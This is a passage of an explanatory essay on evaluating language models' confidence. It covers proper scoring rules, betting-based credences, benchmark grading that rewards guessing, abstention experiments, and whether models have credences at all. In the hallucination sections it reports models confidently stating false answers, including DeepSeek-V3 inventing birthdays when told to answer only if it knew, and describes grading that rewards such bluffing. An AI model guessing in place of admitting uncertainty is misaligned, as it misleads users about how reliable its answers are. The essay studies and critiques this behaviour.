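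Finding all such scores took half a century. John McCarthy, who had recently coined the term "artificial intelligence", characterized them in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes the subject's growth in the 1970s, when meteorologists, economists and psychologists took up proper scores and the statistician Leonard Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Savage's paper joined the scoring and betting traditions, since a proper score gives a person a reason to reveal the same credence that de Finetti had defined by bets.

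A graph can illustrate Gneiting and Raftery's theorem for yes-or-no claims. It plots the best expected reward against the forecaster's credence q. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, this gives the curve −q(1 − q), which sags in the middle. A forecaster who states p has an expected reward equal to the height, at q, of the line tangent to the curve at p. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so stating anything other than q lowers the expected reward by the gap between the line and the curve at q, which is (p − q)² for the Brier score. Any curve that bends upwards throughout gives a strictly proper score in the same way. There are therefore infinitely many such scores, and being proper is no reason to prefer the Brier score to the others.

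An evaluator can also accidentally make a proper score improper by rescaling it so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Forecasters often do this, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the rescaled score is generally improper. For the Brier score, however, Murphy showed that the gain from misstating a credence becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

They also point out that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of cases. Language models sometimes decline to answer, and if a model refuses the hardest questions and the evaluator leaves them out, the model gets an easier test. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who gave models four-choice questions, counted each refusal as a random answer with a stated probability of 25%.

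### One threshold or all of them

The ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true also connects bets to the Brier score. Acting on the claim is like buying the ticket at a price of t. Someone who acts loses t if the claim is false, and someone who doesn't act misses out on 1 − t if it is true. With a credence of p, the expected loss is (1 − p)t from acting and p(1 − t) from not acting, so acting is better when p is above t. The user's bar for acting, t, therefore reflects the relative size of the two losses. At a bar of 0.99, acting on a false claim loses 99 times as much as failing to act on a true one.

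Now suppose that a system states p, that users have bars spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each user acts if p is above their bar. If the claim is true, the users with bars above p miss out, and the average loss is:

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2

If the claim is false, the users with bars below p acted wrongly, and the average loss is:

∫ from 0 to p of t dt = p²/2

Either way, the average loss is half the squared error. So half of a system's Brier score is the average loss across users with every possible bar, compared with users who knew the truth. The same calculation applies to a price list with prices drawn evenly between $0 and $1, so the list and the Brier score give a bettor the same reason to state their credence.

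A yes-or-no test measures the loss at only one confidence threshold. For example, two systems might judge the same 100 claims, 80 of which are true, with one giving every claim a probability of 0.99 and the other giving every claim 0.80.

| User's bar | Total loss with 0.99 | Total loss with 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 4 |

For example, users with a bar of 0.90 act on every claim from the first system and lose 0.90 on each of the 20 false ones, while users of the second system with the same bar don't act and miss a gain of 0.10 on each of the 80 true ones. An evaluator who tested both systems at 0.75 would find no difference between them. Their Brier scores are 0.196 and 0.160. Half the difference, 0.018, is the first system's extra average loss per claim, all of which falls on users with bars between 0.80 and 0.99.

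An evaluator can give some bars more weight than others and still have a proper score, a result that goes back to the statistician Mark Schervish in 1989. This answers a possible objection from someone who prefers yes-or-no tests, that real users don't have bars spread evenly from 0 to 1. A hospital, for instance, might have no use for anything below 0.95. The logarithmic score is one example of uneven weighting. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened, and it results from giving a bar at t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0 and 1.

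The choice of weights matters a lot for very confident systems. Suppose that 99% of the claims a system rates at 0.999 are true. Stating 0.99 instead would improve its expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.00998 to 0.00990, but would improve its expected logarithmic score by about a fifth, from 0.070 to 0.056. An evaluator who cares about users with very high bars therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, although it gives an infinite penalty to a system that states 1 and is wrong. If all the users have the same bar, all the weight belongs at that bar, and a yes-or-no test there measures everything that matters to them. The case for probabilities is strongest when evaluators don't know who will use a system, or for what.

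### What bets can fail to measure

Ramsey considered the betting method fundamentally sound but thought it inexact because an extra dollar matters less to richer people, some people particularly like or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet can change a person's opinion. Critics have since developed all three points.

Someone with $1,000 in savings and a credence of 0.9 in a claim could reasonably refuse to stake $900 to win $200, even though their expected gain would be 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $900, or $90. An observer who ignored their caution would conclude that their credence was below 900/1,100, or about 0.82. Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices. He recommends asking people for their probabilities directly, as economists have increasingly done in surveys since the early 1990s.

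Paying people by a proper score doesn't remove the difficulty. A Brier score that pays in dollars amounts to a bundle of bets, and a cautious person can make the payment less variable by stating a number closer to 0.5 than their credence. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concludes that to recover someone's belief from a proper score, you first have to know everything that shapes their attitude to uncertainty. One remedy, the binarized scoring rule in Healy's catalogue, pays in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in dollars. The only outcomes are then winning and not winning, so someone who just wants the best chance of winning has no reason to misstate their credence. The rule doesn't help with people who treat a 10% chance as larger than it is.

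Other people won't bet at all. Williamson mentions someone who refuses on religious grounds and may have a high credence that gamblers go to hell. In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave the more extreme example of a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences, so no payoff would move him. If such a monk is possible, a credence can't just be a disposition to bet. This is a serious problem for defining credences by bets, but a much smaller one for measuring them that way. Williamson accepts that bets are at least a moderately good guide to the credences of fairly rational people who are willing to make them.

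Offering a bet can also change the confidence it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that whether someone accepts a bet depends on their credence once they face the offer, which may differ from their credence now. If a stranger proposes a large bet that the rodeo hall of fame isn't in Idaho, a sensible person would wonder what the stranger knows. A system could likewise take an evaluator's offer as a hint that its answer is wrong. A price list reduces this risk because a full range of prices contains no hint about the answer.

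*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* also covers cases in which making the bet would affect whether the claim is true. Someone may be confident of sleeping well tonight, but not if they have bet $10,000 on it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking about settled facts, such as the hall of fame's location in Idaho, which a bet can't change. The problem is harder to avoid when a system bets on its own future success at a task, because the stakes might change how it approaches the task.

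### When nobody knows what a model values

All these methods assume that the bettor wants the prize. Experimenters can usually assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, argue that the assumption that a language model has any particular preferences is "strong and hard to justify", and that it is difficult to make a simulated reward credible. When a prompt offers a model $1 if the answer is Idaho, no money is actually paid. The model might refuse the bet because its credence is low, because it learned in training to turn down gambles, or because the prize doesn't affect what it does.

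Yamin and colleagues respond with tests that don't assume particular preferences. They applied the tests to medical diagnoses, so the probabilities were about patients rather than the models' own answers. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same patient in another, so that stating the number couldn't influence the decision. Then they checked whether the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the probabilities had left out. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a probability of 0.3 and chooses to treat half of them. If 45 of the treated patients have the disease and only 15 of the others do, the model's choices separate the patients better than its stated probabilities do, so those choices must depend on more than the stated 0.3.

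A system that chose at random and stated random numbers would pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require the decisions to shift consistently towards the actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. They still assume that the value the system places on an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease. Without that assumption, any behaviour would fit some set of preferences.

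The other reply is that a proper score can be useful even if the model has no incentive to score well. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish using scores to encourage honest reports from using them to compare forecasts or fit statistical models. When statisticians choose a model's settings to get the best average on a strictly proper score, the settings approach the true ones as the data accumulate, if the true ones are among the options. The model needs no incentive because the statistician adjusts it. Scores can similarly be used to choose between finished systems. If the systems answer enough of the same questions, the one with the best Brier score is the one whose stated probabilities are closest, in average squared distance, to the actual chances.

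ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the Brier score as aligning a model's incentives with honest reporting. A model gains nothing by scoring well on their test, so it is safer to say that accurate probabilities get the best expected score, whatever produces them. A good score doesn't show what the model believes, though, because developers could train a system to state accurate probabilities that play no part in its other decisions.

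## The case for testing whether a system says "I don't know"

One of those other decisions is whether to answer at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluators should build this decision into their tests. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

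Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a hallucination. A low probability next to each date would have warned the user, but so would "I don't know", which the prompt asked for. The paper, most of whose authors work at OpenAI, explains why models guess instead and proposes changing how evaluators grade them.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, fits it to a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. They compare writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random errors. The model counts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is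 the number of valid statements, then:

share of the model's output that is wrong ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, compares how often statements above the cut-off occur in the training source with how often the model writes them. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. If a model misclassifies 10% of such statements and δ is close to zero, at least 19% of what it writes about birthdays will be false.

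Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn one by seeing it. In the paper's example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of cases seen only once to estimate how often the next case will be new.

The proof covers roughly calibrated pretrained models, but finished systems can avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a public summary of the paper, also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Developers could teach models to abstain in post-training, the later stage that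 shapes how a model responds to users. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage abstaining.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a system has a credence of p in its best guess, its expected score is p for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

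Suppose two models face 100 questions. Both can correctly answer 60 and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 4 more right and scores about 64, with no penalty for its roughly 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to users' requests from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, and it may mark a wrong guess as right.

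They therefore doubt that adding more hallucination tests will be enough. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", its developers can fix this with one extra test, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every other benchmark its developers report.

This is an argument about incentives, and the 2025 paper contains no experiment in which changing the grading reduced hallucinations. A version published in *Nature* in April 2026 emphasises grading in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*. The notes to its code, *Reproducing the experiments*, describe a new experiment that gives four frontier models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, under different instructions about abstaining. This kind of experiment can show how far abstention depends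 on the instructions, but not how the models would behave if developers had trained them under different grading.

### Telling the system how sure to be

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the system the rule. Each question comes with a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if the system is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the system's credence in its answer is p, its expected score from answering is:

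p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t, so a system gets the best expected score by following the instruction. The table gives the expected score from answering at three targets.

| Credence | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
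| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. At t = 0.75, the model that abstained on 40 questions still scores 60, while the one that guessed drops from 64 to −44 (64 − 36 × 3). Ordinary grading sets t = 0.

Some exams for people have penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers had also tried such penalties on language models, but mostly in special hallucination tests and without mentioning the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want prompts to state the confidence target in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on.

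The penalty for a wrong answer need not match the harm a mistake would do, which depends on the application and the users. A stated confidence target can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, and still be fair, because every system is told how sure it must be before answering. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model does better when the penalty is high and a bold one does better when it is low, so no model is best in general unless it is always right.

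### Behavioural calibration

If the confidence target t is stated, the best policy for any value of t is to answer when the chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The system has to give the most useful reply in which it is at least t confident, but it doesn't have to state a probability. The reply can become vaguer as t rises. If a model has a credence of 0.3 that someone's birthday is 30 September and 0.95 that it is in the autumn, it could give the date at a target of 0.25 and say "sometime in autumn" at 0.9.

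They prefer behavioural calibration to asking for numbers partly because numbers can sound odd in conversation, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." They also point out that a right answer can be worded in exponentially many ways. Behavioural calibration avoids this problem because an auditor only has to compare accuracy and error rates at different confidence targets.

Neither reason is a strong objection to asking for probabilities in a test. Evaluators can ask for a number that the finished product never shows its users. The problem of many wordings affects token probabilities, but a model can write "80%" after any wording of an answer. The better reason to test abstention is that users depend on what a system does when it is unsure, and such a test measures that directly. Kalai and colleagues allow that stated probabilities are sometimes useful, and they describe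 right, wrong and "I don't know" as a "false trichotomy" that is still better than two categories.

### When the model is told the payoffs

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fixed models respond to payoffs stated in a prompt. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 0.7. The payoffs therefore imply a threshold of 0.7 without stating it. The prompt also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. No points were actually awarded, and the payoffs were not used in training.

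The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess to see whether it would have been wrong. They compared the full prompt with a plain question and with a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Plain question | Told to abstain when uncertain | Full prompt |
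|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% answered, 53.3% of those wrong | 29.0% answered, 22.0% wrong | 56.4% answered, 35.5% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% answered, 44.4% wrong | 70.4% answered, 32.5% wrong | 70.6% answered, 32.2% wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% answered, 68.3% wrong | 0.2% answered, 12.1% wrong | 44.7% answered, 51.5% wrong |

The middle column shows how much models differ when they have to choose their own threshold for answering. Given the same instruction, Gemini answered seven questions in ten and Llama answered almost none. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on 63.6% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19.2% of those it would have got right, so its abstentions were far from random.

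All three models still answered too often given the payoffs. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, so it averaged 0.29 points per answer (0.645 − 0.355), when abstaining would have earned it 0.4. By the same calculation, Gemini averaged about 0.36 points per answer and Llama slightly less than zero, so all three would have scored higher by never answering.

The models also responded to the wrong payoffs. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves the break-even point from 0.7 to above 0.99, so a system maximising its score would have answered only the questions it was surest of. But GPT-5 mini's behaviour depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for a wrong answer. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number made almost no difference, as would be true of a system maximising its score.

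Zong and colleagues also tried collecting stated confidences and keeping the most confident answers. When both methods kept the same number of answers, this one did better for GPT-5 mini, with 32.3% of the kept answers wrong against 35.5% for the full prompt. The full prompt did better for Llama, with 51.5% wrong against 57.1%, and slightly better for Gemini. When the request for a confidence was removed from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions, down from 56%, and its abstentions were less well targeted. So asking for a number helped the model decide when to abstain, at least in this experiment.

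Every PopQA question has an answer that someone could look up. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*, which instead tests models on questions where abstaining is the right response. Zong and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing the system prompt can materially affect how often a model abstains.

Questions that rest on a false assumption are a good reason to want more than a probability for each answer. If a user asks what year someone got married and that person never married, a system could accurately give every year a probability near zero, but the user still wouldn't learn what is wrong with the question. An evaluator who wanted numbers would have to ask the system separately how likely the question is to have an answer.

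### When the system has to guess the rule

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a set of documents before they answer, and companies use them to answer questions about their own files. Searching reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to three commercial systems, three times each, and deducted 4 points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only if the system's credence in its answer is above 0.8. They didn't tell the systems about the penalty because they wanted to measure how the products behave as sold.

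For 18 of the questions, the document the researchers had collected turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as "canaries", which a system that relies on its documents should decline to answer, and counted any answer to a canary as wrong even if it was true.

| System | Right | Abstained | Right when answering | Average score | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
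| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.767 | 16.7% |
| Model without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | −1.933 | not applicable |

Gemini comes first on ordinary accuracy, but OpenAI's system leads when a wrong answer loses 1, 2, 4 or 9 points. Gemini is second at a penalty of 4 and third at 9. The model without documents scores far below 0, which is what a system that always abstains would score.

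The canaries test whether a system declines questions its documents don't cover, which is different from testing its confidence. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials and got 33 right, presumably from what its underlying model had learned in training. Without the special rule for canaries, it would score about 0.85, close to 0.87 for OpenAI's system. But it was right on only 62% of the canaries it answered, so at a threshold of 0.8 it should have declined these questions as a group if it could tell that its documents didn't cover them.

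The study is by do Rosario and colleagues, who work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three systems. They disclose this and have released their logs. After the run, they found that the OpenAI and Gemini systems had received wording for declining while CustomGPT.ai's hadn't, so the abstention rates aren't strictly comparable. With only 18 canaries, the contrast between Gemini and the other two is clear, but the study can't rank those two against each other.

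A low score in such a test can mean that a system poorly estimates how likely its answers are to be right, or that it uses a different threshold for answering than the scoring rewards. Suppose two systems have the same perfectly calibrated credences on 100 questions, 0.9 for half of them and 0.7 for the rest. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and "I don't know" scores 0. The first system answers whenever its credence is above 0.6. On average it gains 0.5 points on each of the easier questions and loses 0.5 on each of the harder ones, so its expected score is 0. The second answers only above 0.95, so it never answers and also scores 0. If the evaluator told both systems to use a threshold of 0.8, they would answer only the easier questions and score 25 on average.

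A buyer can still use the untold test to find which product suits someone who minds a wrong answer four times as much as they value a right one. Public leaderboards can serve the same purpose when they count wrong answers separately. One that does is AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the test's highest accuracy, 57%, when the model came out in April 2026, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

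If that rate applies to the remaining 43% of questions, the model got about 38% of all questions wrong and abstained on about 5%. With a penalty of 1, it would average about 0.2 points per question. With a penalty of 3, it would average below −0.5, worse than a system that never answers. GPT-5.5 might have abstained more if a prompt had told it the penalty. OpenAI has since released newer models.

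### Does a plain answer claim knowledge?

The knowledge norm of assertion, which Williamson defended in 1996, also gives a philosophical reason to test whether a system says "I don't know". According to this norm, people should assert something only if they know it. In an example from Zong and colleagues, you have been injured and ask a friend how long you have to file a complaint, and the friend says a year. A friend who has only watched legal dramas should have said "I don't know", but one who has just filed their own case in the same court might reasonably answer. If answering without a hedge amounts to claiming knowledge, evaluators should check whether a system that simply writes "Idaho" was entitled to make that claim.

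Philosophers support the norm with two observations about how people talk. It is often natural to respond to a statement by asking "How do you know?", and it sounds wrong to say "It's raining but I don't know it". If Miriam has one ticket in a large lottery, it also sounds wrong to say "Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose", though adding "I think" at the start makes it fine.

Confidence targets fit this norm only loosely. Lottie's lottery ticket is so likely to lose that, at any target in the table, a system should answer that it will lose, even though the system doesn't know this. The canaries are closer to a test of knowledge, because even a true answer counts against a system if it didn't come from the documents.

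Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject the norm. They argue that people can reasonably assert things they don't know and aren't sure of, sometimes with a credence below 0.5. In one of their cases, Liam thinks it is 55% likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner and 25% likely that he will bring Chinese. When asked what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", which seems ordinary. In another, 98 guests have accepted an invitation and each has an independent 1% chance of not coming. The host can say that 98 people will be there, although the chance of this is 37%.

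A defender of the knowledge norm could reply that these are predictions or guesses and that real assertions require more. Mandelkern and Dorst know of no independent criterion for telling the two apart, and if assertions are defined as statements that require knowledge, the norm is true but uninformative. They also point out that it would sound odd for Liam to add "but I don't know that he will", just as a similar addition would from someone reporting the weather, so this oddity isn't special to strong claims.

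Their most useful example for evaluators is a game show. A contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started, the host says she has to guess, and she replies, "The war started in 1760." Her reply is acceptable even though everyone has just heard her say she doesn't know. A model taking a test with right-or-wrong grading is in much the same position, at least if it can tell how the test works, so its answers are weak evidence that it claims to know them. Answering a chatbot user's question about a drug interaction is different, because the user hasn't asked for a guess.

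Mandelkern and Dorst think that the standard for asserting something varies with context, and that speakers trade accuracy against being informative. If they are right, we can infer little about a system's credence from a plain answer until someone sets the standard, which can be done by stating a confidence target. Someone who accepts the knowledge norm needs the target less to interpret an answer, but can still use it to give every system the same test.

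### One threshold or several

Advocates of graded probabilities can accept that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing and still object that a single confidence target loses information, because a system gives the same reply at every credence above it. If the evaluator doesn't state the target, the result also depends on how the system uses "know", as it did for systems A and B. The PopQA experiment's instruction to abstain when uncertain probably had this problem. It is hard to believe that Llama was uncertain about 99.8% of the questions in the same sense that Gemini was uncertain about 30% of them.

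Evaluators can recover much of the lost information by varying the confidence target, t. Asking each question at targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 places the system's credence in one of four ranges. A system that answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but abstains at 0.9 should have a credence between 0.75 and 0.9, and the evaluator can check whether 75% to 90% of such answers are right. For a fixed set of answers, a suitably weighted average of scores over all targets ranks systems in the same order as the Brier score.

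This takes a separate run for each target, whereas asking for a probability takes only one. It also assumes that the system responds to the target, and GPT-5 mini's weak response to larger penalties suggests that some models won't do so reliably. A model might answer when the target is 0.9 but abstain when it is 0.75, which no single credence could explain. But such failures are worth finding, and asking only for probabilities wouldn't reveal them. A developer who planned to make a product more cautious by raising the target would need to know that it doesn't work.

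## The case for doubting that there are credences to measure

A model that answers when the confidence target is 0.9 but abstains when it is 0.75 may be bad at following instructions, or it may have no credence in its answer at all. Evaluators tend to assume that the model has some degree of belief to measure, whether they ask for probabilities or test abstention. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that even if they do, the usual techniques for measuring them may not track them.

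### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold without meaning that it has thoughts. Keeling and Street consider whether talk of a model's confidence is similarly loose. It might be shorthand for the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. But researchers also describe models as confident in claims such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which isn't about what word comes next.

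Researchers might instead use "credences" to mean any numbers they can get out of a model and make accurate, whatever produces them. Keeling and Street reject this reading because many researchers say they want models to be honest about their own confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans, for instance, warned that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if reporting a credence differs from producing an accurate number.

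This is good evidence about what researchers mean, but an evaluator doesn't have to mean the same thing. A hospital that wants to know how many answers marked 80% are right can count the correct ones, whether or not the model has credences. Doubts about credences matter once someone concludes that the model was honest when it wrote "80%", or that it will act cautiously because it said it was unsure.

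### Whether models have credences

Economists often treat credences as a summary of someone's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who study language models must mean mental states that help cause behaviour. These researchers expect credences to explain how a model works, and a summary of its choices couldn't explain those choices. On this view, a model's credences would be the same kind of state as a person's, but in a computer instead of a brain.

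Keeling and Street set aside what models say about themselves, since a system trained to imitate human language would talk about its confidence whether or not it had any. They find it more promising to ask what best explains a model's abilities. Some models can move around a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language.

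Evidence also comes from probes, separate programs trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether the sentence the model is processing is true. They do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this needn't be belief, because a probe would work equally well if the model had desires whose strength was correlated with the truth. Even a belief-like marker for "true" wouldn't be a credence unless it came in degrees. Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that the evidence was inconclusive.

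### Why the usual techniques might fail

Keeling and Street object to stated numbers because a model picks each word by weighted random choice. A model that writes "80%" might have written "70%" on another run, so whether it reports its credence correctly is partly a matter of chance. That is a good reason to distrust a single report, but averaging reduces random error. Keeling and Street accept that if most of 100 replies fell between 93% and 97%, one could plausibly infer a credence of about 95%. Averaging wouldn't help with a model that says 95% about everything.

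When a model gives different probabilities for the same question, the variation may not all be error. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. The questions were about the world, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, rather than about the models' own answers. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two runs may therefore differ because the model reached different conclusions. If so, an evaluator has to decide whether a credence belongs to the model or to one conversation with it.

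Agreement among repeated samples depends on settings that the user chooses. A model gives each possible next word a score x, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of word k = exp(x_k/T) / Σ exp(x_i/T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between words' probabilities, and a high one flattens them. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of words whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers the rodeo question with "Idaho" with probability 0.7 and "Texas" with probability 0.3.

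| Setting | Share of samples that say "Idaho" |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% |
| Temperature 2 | 60% |
| Temperature 1, top-p threshold of 0.6 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, so these shares can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, typically the value used in training, and discarding no words, but they see no positive reason to think the share would then match a credence. It clearly wouldn't on some questions, since a model asked to name a prime below 208 could give twenty different answers and be certain that each is correct.

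Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they belong to words and credences belong to claims. Someone has to supply a rule for getting from one to the other. Suppose a model is asked whether the hall of fame is in Idaho, and its first word has these probabilities:

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure" or "Absolutely" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
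| Something irrelevant | 0.08 |

If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.50. This rule arbitrarily ignores the other ways of agreeing. Including them gives 0.60, but then the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing don't add up to 1. A third rule divides by their total, which gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Keeling and Street reject this rule too because it ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with the degree of confidence the word conveys.

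An evaluator can avoid most of this by limiting the reply to "True" or "False", as Kadavath and colleagues did. But the probabilities can still change when the evaluator rewords the question as "Is it true that the hall of fame is in Idaho?", and Keeling and Street know of no principled way to choose between wordings.

They add that the three techniques aren't independent. The model's word probabilities determine both the number it writes when asked for one and how often its samples agree, so a distortion in those probabilities can affect all three results. Agreement between the techniques is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

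These objections show that nobody has explained why the readings should track credences, but the readings might still do so. People used thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, and came to trust them partly by checking that different thermometers agreed.

### Standards for finding a belief inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose checks of this kind for a model's internal activity. They think bets and proper scores won't work, since a model is never actually paid. But they also reject the common sceptical argument that a language model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences of words, since what training rewards is different from how the model succeeds. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about some things in the process. Tracking the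 truth might likewise help a model predict text.

Whether any model does so is an open question for them. They set four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, the beliefs read from the representation are mostly true. If they come in degrees, they do well on a strictly proper score.
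- **Coherence:** they roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, and they don't change when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading them works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation in producing its output.

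All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein use failed probes to show why meeting one isn't enough. One probe was over 80% accurate on simple facts. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, so it had presumably found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. There is some evidence against uniformity too. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth seemed to correspond to different patterns of activity for statements about cities and for their negations.

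Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice.

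Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because there was so little behaviour to study. They wrote in 2024 that language models didn't engage in long-term planning, but agents now carry out long tasks and make many more decisions that researchers can study. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for looking inside models are too fragile by themselves and should be grounded in what models do.

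### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

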